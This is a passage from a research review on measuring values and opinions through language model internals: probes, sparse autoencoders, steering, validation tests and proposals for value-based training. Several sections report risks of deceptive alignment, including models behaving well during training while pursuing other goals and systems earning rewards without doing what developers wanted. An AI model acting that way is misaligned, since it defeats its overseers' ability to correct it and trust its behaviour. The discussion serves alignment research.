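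The comparison also depends on how researchers question the model. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, put 84 political questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They divided Americans into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. In one approach, the model answered 20 times as a single member of the group. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option.

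In 77.3 percent of the combinations, asking the model for percentages gave a result closer to a survey of about 60,000 people than asking it to play individuals did. The researchers measured error on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how far the predicted responses would have to move to match the real ones. The error averaged 0.09 when the model estimated percentages, about 0.11 lower than when it played individuals. The imaginary individuals often all gave the same answer, so their opinions varied far less than real people's. The direct estimates varied slightly too much.

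The remaining errors were also partly predictable. A regression using only the question, the group and the prompt explained about 53 percent of the variation in overall error on questions it had not seen. A pollster could therefore estimate in advance where the percentages are less trustworthy, without access to the network. The regression could not predict the errors of the imaginary individuals at all. The survey also came out several months before the model's training data ended, however, so the model may have seen summaries of the results.

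Ball and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave for individuals described to it as its answers. Internals that beat those probabilities may not beat a direct estimate of how a group votes. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared models' answers with American and German surveys and found that the method of obtaining an answer affected the match far more than the choice of survey did.

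Direct estimates can still be badly wrong. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined language models' near-daily predictions of how American voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. All nine model configurations overestimated the share of voters with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, by 10 to 40 points. The median prediction was about 60 percent, and GPT-4o predicted more than 80 percent when polls showed an almost even split. Errors for Donald Trump were mostly 5 to 10 points and changed direction depending on the poll. Internet access did not reliably make the predictions more accurate.

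The researchers suggest that the models had seen much more text about Trump than about Harris, because she had become the candidate only that summer. Reading a model's internals would not necessarily correct this kind of error, because the internals are learned from the same training text. It could help if the model contained a better estimate that did not appear in its answer.

### What research on factual questions suggests

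Researchers have tested for such hidden knowledge more often with factual questions, where they can check each answer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) initially reported that a direction computed from 50 labelled examples chose the right answer far more often than the model's own probabilities did, by 38 to 52 percentage points on a test of common misconceptions. However, only the direction had the benefit of labelled examples. The team has since renamed the paper "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not".

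A better baseline can remove most of the apparent advantage of using internals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model's answers were correct. Adding internal representations to the answer probabilities raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.68. But features of the question alone brought the AUC to the same level, and adding the internals to those features raised it only to 0.73, an increase that chance could explain. The internals did provide extra information for comparing two answers to the same question. The equivalent for opinions would be to predict how two groups differ on one issue, rather than which issues are easy to predict.

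*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that internals improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points. It suggests that a model has to represent whether it is about to refuse, because its own computation produces the refusal, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer relates to the world. The share of pensioners who vote for a party is also a fact about the world, so a model's internals may not represent it more accurately than its answers do.

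### Does post-training distort the answers?

Post-training is the most plausible reason for a gap between the two estimates. It rewards or penalises what the model writes, so it affects the internals only indirectly. A base model learns to spread its probability over the things a described voter might say next, and post-training then teaches it to give an answer that raters prefer. It could do this by changing how the last layers turn party scores into words, while leaving the scores almost intact.

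Refusals are the clearest example. In the data that Parikh and colleagues used, Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict opinions of Harris but gave predictions for Trump. The researchers suspect that safety training caused the refusals. If so, the model might contain a usable estimate that it was trained not to output, although nobody has shown that it does.

The higher win rates in post-trained models fit this explanation but do not establish it, because a win rate shows only which estimate is closer. In this invented example, the numbers are average errors in percentage points:

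| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 16 |
| Internal reading | 12 | 14 |

Post-training raises the error of the answers from 10 points to 16 and that of the internals from 12 to 14. The internals therefore become more accurate than the answers, even though both get worse, and the extra distortion of the answers is 4 points. The internals would also have become more accurate than the answers if their error had fallen from 12 to 8 while that of the answers stayed at 10, but neither would have been distorted. Researchers therefore need to report the errors of both the answers and the internals, before and after post-training.

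Post-training also seems to change the internals. Ball and colleagues (2025) found that the internal scores of most base models favoured the right-wing populist AfD, while those of post-trained models shifted towards the centre-right CDU and parties further left. The team trained new probes for each model, so some of the shift could come from selecting different vectors.

To separate these effects, researchers could train the probe and select the vectors in the base model, then use the same ones in its post-trained version. They should compare the internal readings with the best answers they can get from the model, including direct estimates of percentages. If the internal readings stay close to the survey while even those answers move away from it, that would be evidence that post-training hides knowledge about people.

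## What does a value feature show, and how can that be checked?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that activates on passages about splitting an inheritance, refereeing a match and paying men and women the same wage, and labels it "fairness". The label could mean three things:

- *Concept:* the model registers that a passage concerns fairness, whoever wrote it and whatever they think.
- *Attribution:* the model represents that someone holds the value, such as a character, the user or the people of a country.
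- *Disposition:* the model itself tends to act on the value, for example when someone asks it to divide a bonus among colleagues.

Researchers usually choose a feature's name by looking at the texts that activate it most, but those texts are evidence only that the model has the concept. Measuring human values requires evidence that the model attributes a value to a whole population, while auditing a model requires evidence of how the model itself tends to behave.

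### Concepts and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains why finding a concept in a model reveals little about the model's attitudes towards it. Beliefs, desires and suppositions are attitudes to propositions, which are complete claims such as "it is hot outside". If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition doesn't reveal the attitude, because a system that represents "banks often refuse loans to this group" may believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal.

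Chalmers says that evidence for what an internal state represents can come from information, meaning what the state correlates with, or from use, meaning what it causes. Probes rely on information, while steering relies on use. Researchers have combined the two methods for belief-like states. They trained probes to read the positions of pieces from a model that plays the board game Othello, and when they changed the representation, the model made moves that suited the altered board. Goals are harder to study this way because researchers can't check them against a known answer, as they can with the positions of pieces. To train a probe for a model's goals, they would already need to know some of those goals.

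A single dictionary can also contain features of different kinds. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so this feature may correspond to a behaviour, while other features in the dictionary correspond to concepts such as Rwanda or neuroscience.

Some probes recover whole propositions. Chalmers discusses work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which belong together, so the output is "Greg lives in Italy" instead of a list of topics. An equivalent for values would need to identify the person, the value, and whether the person accepts or rejects it.

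### Whose attitude is it?

Research on emotions shows how much it matters whose emotion a feature represents. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories the model had written about characters who felt them. Each direction was active when its emotion was relevant at that point in the text. When a passage described two people with different emotions, a later mention of one person reactivated the direction for that person's emotion but not the other's.

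An emotion direction can be active even when no one in the conversation feels that emotion. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" direction more active, although the user was just as cheerful.

The same directions influenced the model's own choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. One direction can therefore help a model describe other people and affect what the model does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering cannot show that an emotion is the model's own, because a model also uses emotion concepts to predict text about fictional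 characters and users.

### A model's own values and the roles it plays

An instruction can make a model express almost any value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares the values a model expresses when instructed with those it expresses unprompted, which the paper calls intrinsic. Models answered 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations, both without instructions about values and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the difference in mean activations gave an intrinsic and a prompted direction for each value.

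The two directions for a value partly overlapped. Amplifying the network units that contributed to both directions made the model express the value more, often with a larger effect than amplifying the units specific to one. The shared part of the directions reproduced Schwartz's circle, but the differences between them did not.

To see what each direction added, the researchers removed its overlap with the other and steered the model again. The table shows the average rise in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on a six-point values questionnaire in five languages.

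| Direction | Whole direction | Without the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.62 |

The prompted direction therefore contains much more that works on its own. Part of this is a general tendency to follow instructions. When the researchers subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with one another, so much of what an instruction adds is the same whichever value it names. For achievement, the units specific to the intrinsic direction responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks. Units specific to the prompted direction more often responded to definitions and keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security.

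A direction for tradition derived by telling a model to be traditional will partly measure obedience. Unprompted answers are a better source for studying the model's own tendencies. A high reading on the part shared by the prompted and unprompted directions cannot show whether the model is playing a role, because that part is active either way. A reading on the difference between the two directions might show this, although the study only suggests this use.

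"Intrinsic" is also a relative term, because removing the instruction still leaves the model in its default role. These models had all gone through post-training, and Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant that post-training produces to a character in a novel.

### What carries over from word vectors

Researchers now choose contrasting texts instead of seed words, and texts can differ in many more ways than single words can, including setting, length and tone. Cho and colleagues built a moral direction from 48 descriptions of good actions and 48 of bad ones. When tested on other material, it correlated with people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios but not with the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

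Those controls are easy to pass because a property like wetness has little to do with morality. Economic value is easier to confuse with morality. Cho and colleagues placed objects of known price in their moral sentences, such as a watch on the wrist of a nurse at a kidney donation. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of the objects' economic value correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings and at only 0.24 with real prices. A useful control therefore has to be something the direction could plausibly be measuring instead of morality.

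Pleasantness is still the most obvious alternative explanation for a value feature. The largest source of variation among Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. If one set of contrast texts is more pleasant than the other, that difference is likely to affect the direction strongly. Cho and colleagues report that sentiment does not explain the overlap between moral and economic value, but they accept that their moral direction may partly reflect sentiment.

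Word frequency can still distort readings, as it did with names in word vectors, and it also affects which features a dictionary contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial representations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them frequent, while accounting for 71 percent of the variation in the representations. A value that people seldom write about may therefore have no feature of its own, even if many people hold it.

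Surveys remain the main external test of claims about people, but they cannot test whether a model has a concept or a disposition. Testing for a concept requires comparing the model's readings of texts with human labels, while testing for a disposition requires observing what the model does.

### When the probe does the learning

A word's projection involves no training beyond the choice of seed words, but a probe learns from labels, and a flexible one can learn a task that the representation hardly supports. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

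selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe for fairness scores 92 percent and its control scores 88 percent, selectivity is only 4 points, and most of the probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity. If the control scores 55 percent, selectivity is 37 points.

Control labels should be designed to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies states from different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe for fairness might instead rely on a story's setting. To test this, the researcher could give all office stories one random label and all school stories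 another, then separately shuffle the real labels within each setting.

A probe with high selectivity may still be detecting pleasantness, because pleasantness is a real property of the texts rather than an artifact of the probe. A probe that scores well on held-out examples can also still fail on other kinds of text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content.

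### Dictionaries that do not agree

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels but introduces other arbitrary choices. Its training starts from random numbers, as it does for word vectors, but these can affect the features much more than they affect word vectors. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting numbers. Only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs.

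Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more stability in a smaller case. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a feature within about 45 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation and had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they covered much the same region of the model's activation space in each run, so the runs often divided the same region into different features.

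The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show that larger dictionaries contain information missing from smaller ones and also merge ideas. A small dictionary might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a single feature for "blue square", because training rewards using fewer features at once. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, a "fairness" feature could become "unfair boss" or "equal pay" in a larger dictionary, and neither size would be the correct one.

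Standard quality tests are not enough to decide which dictionary to trust. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained versions. For editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained versions. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that training found something real.

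In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) conclude from such results that simple probes usually detect a known concept at least as well as dictionary features do, but that dictionaries can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, a researcher could use a dictionary to discover that a model distinguishes loyalty to friends from loyalty to employers, then train a probe to measure each.

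### Missed cases and wrong labels

The texts that activate a feature do not show which similar texts leave it inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 were activated by half the new texts or fewer. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a feature, fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. Poorly matched new texts do not explain the misses, since human judges found 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83 percent for other real examples. The averages may be too high because they exclude rare features.

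Missed cases matter most when a feature misses more of them in some topics than in others. Suppose fairness is equally relevant in 100 passages about sport and 100 about tax, but the feature activates on 90 of the sport passages and 50 of the tax passages. Fairness would then look almost twice as important in sport as in tax. One known cause of missed cases is that a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra if algebra has its own feature. A fairness feature might likewise miss passages about equal pay.

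Labels can also be wrong. Dictionaries are too large for people to inspect, so a language model usually writes the labels. *DECODE* (2026) notes that there are no correct explanations to compare the labels with, and that earlier studies typically checked only about a hundred features by hand. *SAEExplainer* (2026) exposes bad labels by generating new text from them. One feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but sentences written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

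### Steering without reliance

Steering shows that a direction can change what a model does, but the model may not normally rely on that direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a text maze where a wind carries the player onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. The model learned about the outcome in advance in some runs but not in others. The researchers computed a direction separating good outcomes from bad ones and tested whether it measured how good the outcome was.

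The direction passed a test of convergent validity. When they computed it from outcomes reported as numbers, it kept at least 87 percent of its advantage over guessing on outcomes reported in words. It did worse when the history changed. In Qwen3-4B, a direction computed from announced outcomes had an AUC of 0.830 on other announced outcomes but only 0.580 on unannounced ones. Since guessing gives 0.5, it kept

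(0.580 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5) = 0.24

of its advantage, even though in both cases the model had been told how many points the wind had just added or subtracted. The direction mixed the outcome with how the model had learned of it.

Adding the direction changed 3.8 percent of the model's moves, compared with at most 1 percent for random directions. But removing it barely changed the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303. Similarly, Cho and colleagues got unreliable results when they simply deleted their moral direction, so they reversed it instead. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, reports that changing value directions flipped between 50 and 100 percent of choices, but notes that this does not prove the directions govern what models do unprompted.

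### Testing a "fairness" feature

The researcher has to turn the feature's label into a claim that could turn out false, such as "This feature activates when a text describes someone treating one person worse than another without good reason, and its average activation for a practice is higher when more people think the practice is unfair." The researcher should choose the layer, the dictionary and the passing thresholds before seeing any results. All figures below are invented.

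1. **Write new texts from the claim.** People write examples, along with near misses such as a manager who treats everyone equally badly. If the near misses activate the feature as often as the examples do, the label is wrong.

2. **Look for gaps.** The examples should cover sport, pay, courts and family life, in several wordings. If the feature responds to 90 percent of the examples from sport and 30 percent of those about pay, "unfairness" is too broad a label.

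3. **Retrain the dictionary.** The researcher repeats the training with other random starts and sizes. If no similar feature appears in most runs, this one is not a stable unit of measurement, and she should train a probe on the same texts instead.

4. **Run the baselines.** These are a partly random dictionary and, for a probe, control labels. If they separate the examples from the near misses about as well, the earlier success is not evidence for the label.

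5. **Separate unfairness from unpleasantness.** The texts now include pleasant unfairness, such as a party for the boss's newly promoted nephew, and unpleasant fairness, such as losing a well-refereed final. Suppose average activation is 0.9 for unfair and unpleasant texts, 0.3 for unfair and pleasant ones, 0.7 for fair and unpleasant ones, and 0.1 for fair and pleasant ones. Unfairness then adds 0.2 and unpleasantness adds 0.6, so the label is mostly wrong. Similar comparisons should vary how common the words are.

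6. **Change who objects.** In one text the villagers call a rule unfair and a visitor defends it, and in another they swap sides. If the activation stays the same, the feature may still register the topic, but it does not represent who holds the view.

7. **Compare the readings with a survey.** The survey should cover practices and communities that played no part in the earlier steps. If the correlation disappears once pleasantness and word frequency are held constant, the claim about people fails. If simply asking the model predicts the survey equally well, the claim may be true but the feature adds nothing.

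8. **Remove the direction during ordinary tasks.** This step is needed only for a claim about the model's own disposition. The model might draw up a rota of weekend shifts, with no mention of values. If removing the direction changes the rota no more than removing a random one does, there is no evidence that the model relies on it. This result is weaker than the others, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, other parts of a network can compensate for what a researcher removes.

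## How could a reading of values be used in training?

Even a reading that passed all these tests would be only a measurement, and developers would still have to connect it to what a system does. In the boldest proposals, a value concept that the model has learned becomes the system's goal. A more modest approach keeps human judgments as the goal and uses the model's representations to help the system learn from those judgments quickly. The bold proposals are mostly arguments on alignment research forums, while the modest approach has some experimental support.

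### Values as a natural abstraction

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagines a computer model that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict everything they do, so it must contain all the information about their values. But nobody could use it to tell an AI what to aim at, because nothing in the model marks which patterns of molecules are values. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is pointing to human values inside a model, since any model that predicts people well enough will contain them.

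A molecular model of a forest has the same problem with trees. Yet researchers have found single units or directions that respond to trees in networks trained on pictures. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The exact pattern of a tree's bark doesn't affect anything across the valley, so a system with limited capacity does better to drop that detail and keep the summary.

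His group's progress report, *The Plan* (2025), gives the more exact example of a box of gas, in which every collision magnifies any uncertainty about how fast the molecules are moving. After a short time, an observer can predict the gas's behaviour only from its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up using the same three quantities, because these quantities depend on the gas and not on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises the natural abstraction hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that very different minds and programs should converge on the same concepts in this way.

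Wentworth thinks people have values roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction ends up with a simple internal representation of human values. In the comments, however, he is fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, and much less confident about the values themselves. One reason for doubt, from a commenter on *The Plan*, is that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones. Freire and colleagues' results for well-being also show that a model can contain such information without it being easy to find.

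### Getting a system to use the concept

Human feedback only approximates what people value. A system that learns from enough ratings may learn exactly what earns a high rating, such as a confident tone. *Alignment By Default* describes how training could avoid this. Developers first train a model to predict, then give a second system access to it and train that system on human feedback. If the first model already has a simple concept of human values, the easiest way for the second system to score well may be to use that concept.

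This works only if the feedback is good enough to favour the concept of human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters really behave. Wentworth admits that such feedback may not exist. He gives this step a 10 to 20 percent chance if the simple concept is there. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance that it is there gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 percent. He thinks the most likely failure is deception, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to behave well may be selecting for systems that only appear to do so.

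In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes setting an AI's goal directly, which he calls retargeting the search. He assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process, a part that takes in a goal and looks for plans that achieve it. Researchers would find this process and the concept they want as its target, then connect the two by hand. This would remove the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. He also expects that they would have to express the target in the AI's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and to repeat the retargeting as training continues.

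A critic in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubts that such a search process will exist. The critic argues that searching through every plan is too slow, so trained systems will probably rely on shortcuts, which tend to suit only one goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for finding winning moves would be little help.

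Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. For example, measuring straight-line distance in a maze, ignoring the walls, helps to find a route between any start and finish. People also switch between very different tasks. One of his colleagues had dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and posted books abroad before Christmas, among other things. The critic accepted that a trained system could work this way but still expected search to play a smaller part. He added that less ambitious safety methods can use partial knowledge of a model's internals, whereas retargeting needs nearly complete knowledge. *The Plan* still aims at retargeting, but describes how networks represent natural abstractions as a wide-open question.

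### Reading only the world model

If researchers could read everything an AI knows about the world, they might not need to find the search process. They could write a training objective using the concepts in the AI's world model and train a new agent on it. A medical system could then aim for the patient's recovery, as the world model represents it, instead of a normal monitor reading, which someone could produce by tampering with the monitor.

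Supporters expect reading human values from an AI to be easier than reading its plans or desires. They reason that many parts of an AI have to use its knowledge of the world, so it should store that knowledge in a consistent format that researchers could decode all at once. Language models have not stored knowledge this consistently. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it talked about the tower as if it stood there, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Critics add that a single world model may contain several rough copies of a concept, and that which ones it contains depends on how developers trained it.

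### Making an AI fond of a concept

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes (2023) considers a future AI with broadly human abilities that learns somewhat like the brain. One part of it would form thoughts, and another would give each thought a value that determines how attractive it is. He compares his plan to what happens when someone's hero declares the moon wonderful. The admirer starts to enjoy anything to do with the moon, collects moon-themed cards and would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up.

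In his simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If "moon" has a value of 10, "poster" has a value of 0, and both get equal weight, the thought of a moon poster has a value of 5. Developers would find the AI's concept of "human flourishing", perhaps by recording which units are active when people in videos use the phrase, and set that concept's value very high. The AI would then favor plans that involve human flourishing. It should also reject a plan to deceive itself about how people are doing, because it would judge the plan by its current values.

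Byrnes does not know whether the result would be good, and admits that the AI might object if humans changed into something superficially different. He prefers the concept "human flourishing" to "I am being helpful" partly because it is easier to find. Researchers can show the AI examples of people flourishing, but they would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful to find its concept of its own helpfulness, and they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether it is sincere.

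Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, groups this plan with retargeting because both select a goal from what a system has already learned instead of building one up through rewards. In his simpler version for agents that run on language models, a developer states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it as the model interprets it. This doesn't require reading the model's internals, though a reading could help check that interpretation.

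### Learning from human judgments with a head start

In the modest approach, people judge what is good, and the model's representations only help a system apply those judgments to new cases. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this works better when the representations resemble human ones. They imagine a household robot that is scolded for stealing a sweet. Its owner would want it to infer that other thefts are wrong too, without trying them.

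A system can draw that conclusion by comparing actions. In this simplified and invented example, it has learned that stealing a sweet scores 20 out of 100 and that carrying a neighbour's shopping scores 90. It now considers carrying off a neighbour's bicycle. If it gives the theft a weight of 0.8 and the favour a weight of 0.2, it predicts

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34

and leaves the bicycle alone. If "carrying" and "neighbour" make the action look more like the favour, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. The prediction is then 69, and it takes the bicycle.

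Wynn and colleagues rewrote 50 situations from the justice part of the ETHICS dataset as short actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". English-speaking internet users in the United States rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of value, and the researchers averaged 20 ratings for each. People also judged how similar the actions were, and the researchers obtained similarity scores from 16 embedding models and four GPT models. They measured how human-like a model's representations were by the rank correlation between its similarity scores and people's.

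A simple learning program then used each model's similarities, which stayed fixed, in a *multi-armed bandit* task. At each step, the program chose from a random selection of actions and received a reward close to the human rating of its choice. It had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions. The researchers then switched off learning and had it choose among the other 25. They recorded the average reward and the number of bad actions, those rated below 50. Bad actions during learning matter because a real assistant could do harm while learning what its user wanted.

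The table shows how each result correlated with the human-likeness of the representations. If human-like representations help, the correlations should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

| Aspect of value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
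| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like representations were associated with better choices among new actions for every aspect except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on a person's own abilities. The evidence that such representations make learning safer is weaker. With more human-like representations, bad actions were slightly rarer for six aspects but slightly more common for morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, where safety arguably matters most.

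Models differ in many ways besides how human-like they are, so these correlations alone could mislead. The researchers therefore gradually shifted each model's similarities towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. In a separate simulation, they gradually scrambled a perfect set of similarities. Once the scrambling passed a certain point, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity. Human-like similarities were not the best for an unrelated task, in which the reward was the description's length in characters.

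The test has become too easy for chatbots. Nine larger language models chose directly from written lists of actions, and most averaged fewer than one bad action while learning. The correlation between human-likeness and reward fell to 0.1. Harder tests would need more than 50 actions and ratings from people who disagree with one another.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses readings more directly. It trains very simple probes on a model's features to recognise correct factual claims, then uses the probes' scores as the reward for training a second model. The probes need few labelled examples because the features already contain much of the relevant information. The same could be done with human judgments of conduct, but it would be harder to notice if the second model had learned to get high scores without behaving well, because a developer can't check those judgments against the world as easily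 as factual claims.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Critics of Freire and colleagues objected that a model can know what people want without pursuing it, and this objection applies to all the bolder plans. Carlsmith agrees in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, but thinks the knowledge still helps. Evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history nobody had the concept of a gene. A language model, however, learns what honesty and harmlessness mean early in training, so later training can build on those concepts.

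The same knowledge could make things worse. In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Evan Hubinger argues that a model can use its understanding of the training objective to behave well during training while pursuing something else. Retargeting and Byrnes's plan answer this objection by setting the goal directly instead of relying on the model to come to care. Both work only if the system has a part that holds its goal and researchers can find that part. Successful steering alone does not show that these conditions are met.

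### Several concepts that fit

A model trained on text must also have concepts of what people in general, and different groups, say about their values. Another commenter, Chris Leong, points out that human feedback will usually match one of these concepts better than the values themselves. Wentworth replies that this is why he expects alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist. Leong tentatively suggests finding the concepts of what people say and removing them during training, since they may be easier to identify than the values.

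Byrnes's method has a similar weakness, because the units that respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words. He proposes studying when the units are active and what they connect to before changing anything. The earlier test in which villagers and a visitor swap opinions would help, as would passages that describe people flourishing without using the phrase. Wentworth responds by considering easier targets. He guesses that a model is more likely to have a usable concept of what its user intends than of human values.

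### Concepts that move

Even if a reading captures the right concept, the model's representation of that concept may change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied directions for properties such as factuality and ethics. A model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual later, or the reverse. Representations of statements unrelated to the conversation mostly stay the same. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several other studies in which models reorganise their concepts as context builds up. These changes occur without further training, so a reading that was accurate when tested could be wrong later in the same conversation. Developers can at least test for this by repeating the validation at different points in long conversations.

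Learning causes slower changes. "Human flourishing" works as a single concept because health, friendship, freedom and pleasure usually occur together in familiar lives. An AI might think of plans that provide one without the others, and it would have to decide which one the concept meant. Byrnes says his plan gives developers no control over that decision. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains why neither obvious remedy is enough. If developers keep adjusting an AI's desires to fit a reward, the AI may find ways to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. If they stop, it has to extend its old desires to new situations, and the result may depend on the order in which it learned things.

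### Selecting hard on an imperfect reading

A small error in a reading can become a large one when a system searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a reading correlates at 0.79 with true approval, like BERT's moral direction in the comparison with online participants, and that both follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 1,000 options by the reading stands about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the reading. Its expected approval is

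0.79 × 3.24 ≈ 2.6

standard deviations above the mean. The option is worse than it looks, because the search favours options whose errors happen to be positive, but it is still far better than a random choice. With a million options, the figures are about 4.9 and 3.8. The gap has grown from 0.7 to 1.0, and approval is still rising.

This reassuring result depends on the bell curves. Suppose one of the 1,000 options contains something that raises its reading by 6 standard deviations and has no effect on approval. Adding words like "nice" and "friendly" had a similar but smaller effect on the Darmstadt group's score for harming people. The faulty option will almost always have the highest reading and be chosen, but its expected approval is zero, the same as for a random choice. Across all 1,000 options, the correlation between reading and approval falls only from 0.79 to about 0.78. Researchers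 who tested the reading on 117 of the options, picked at random, would miss the faulty one 88 percent of the time.

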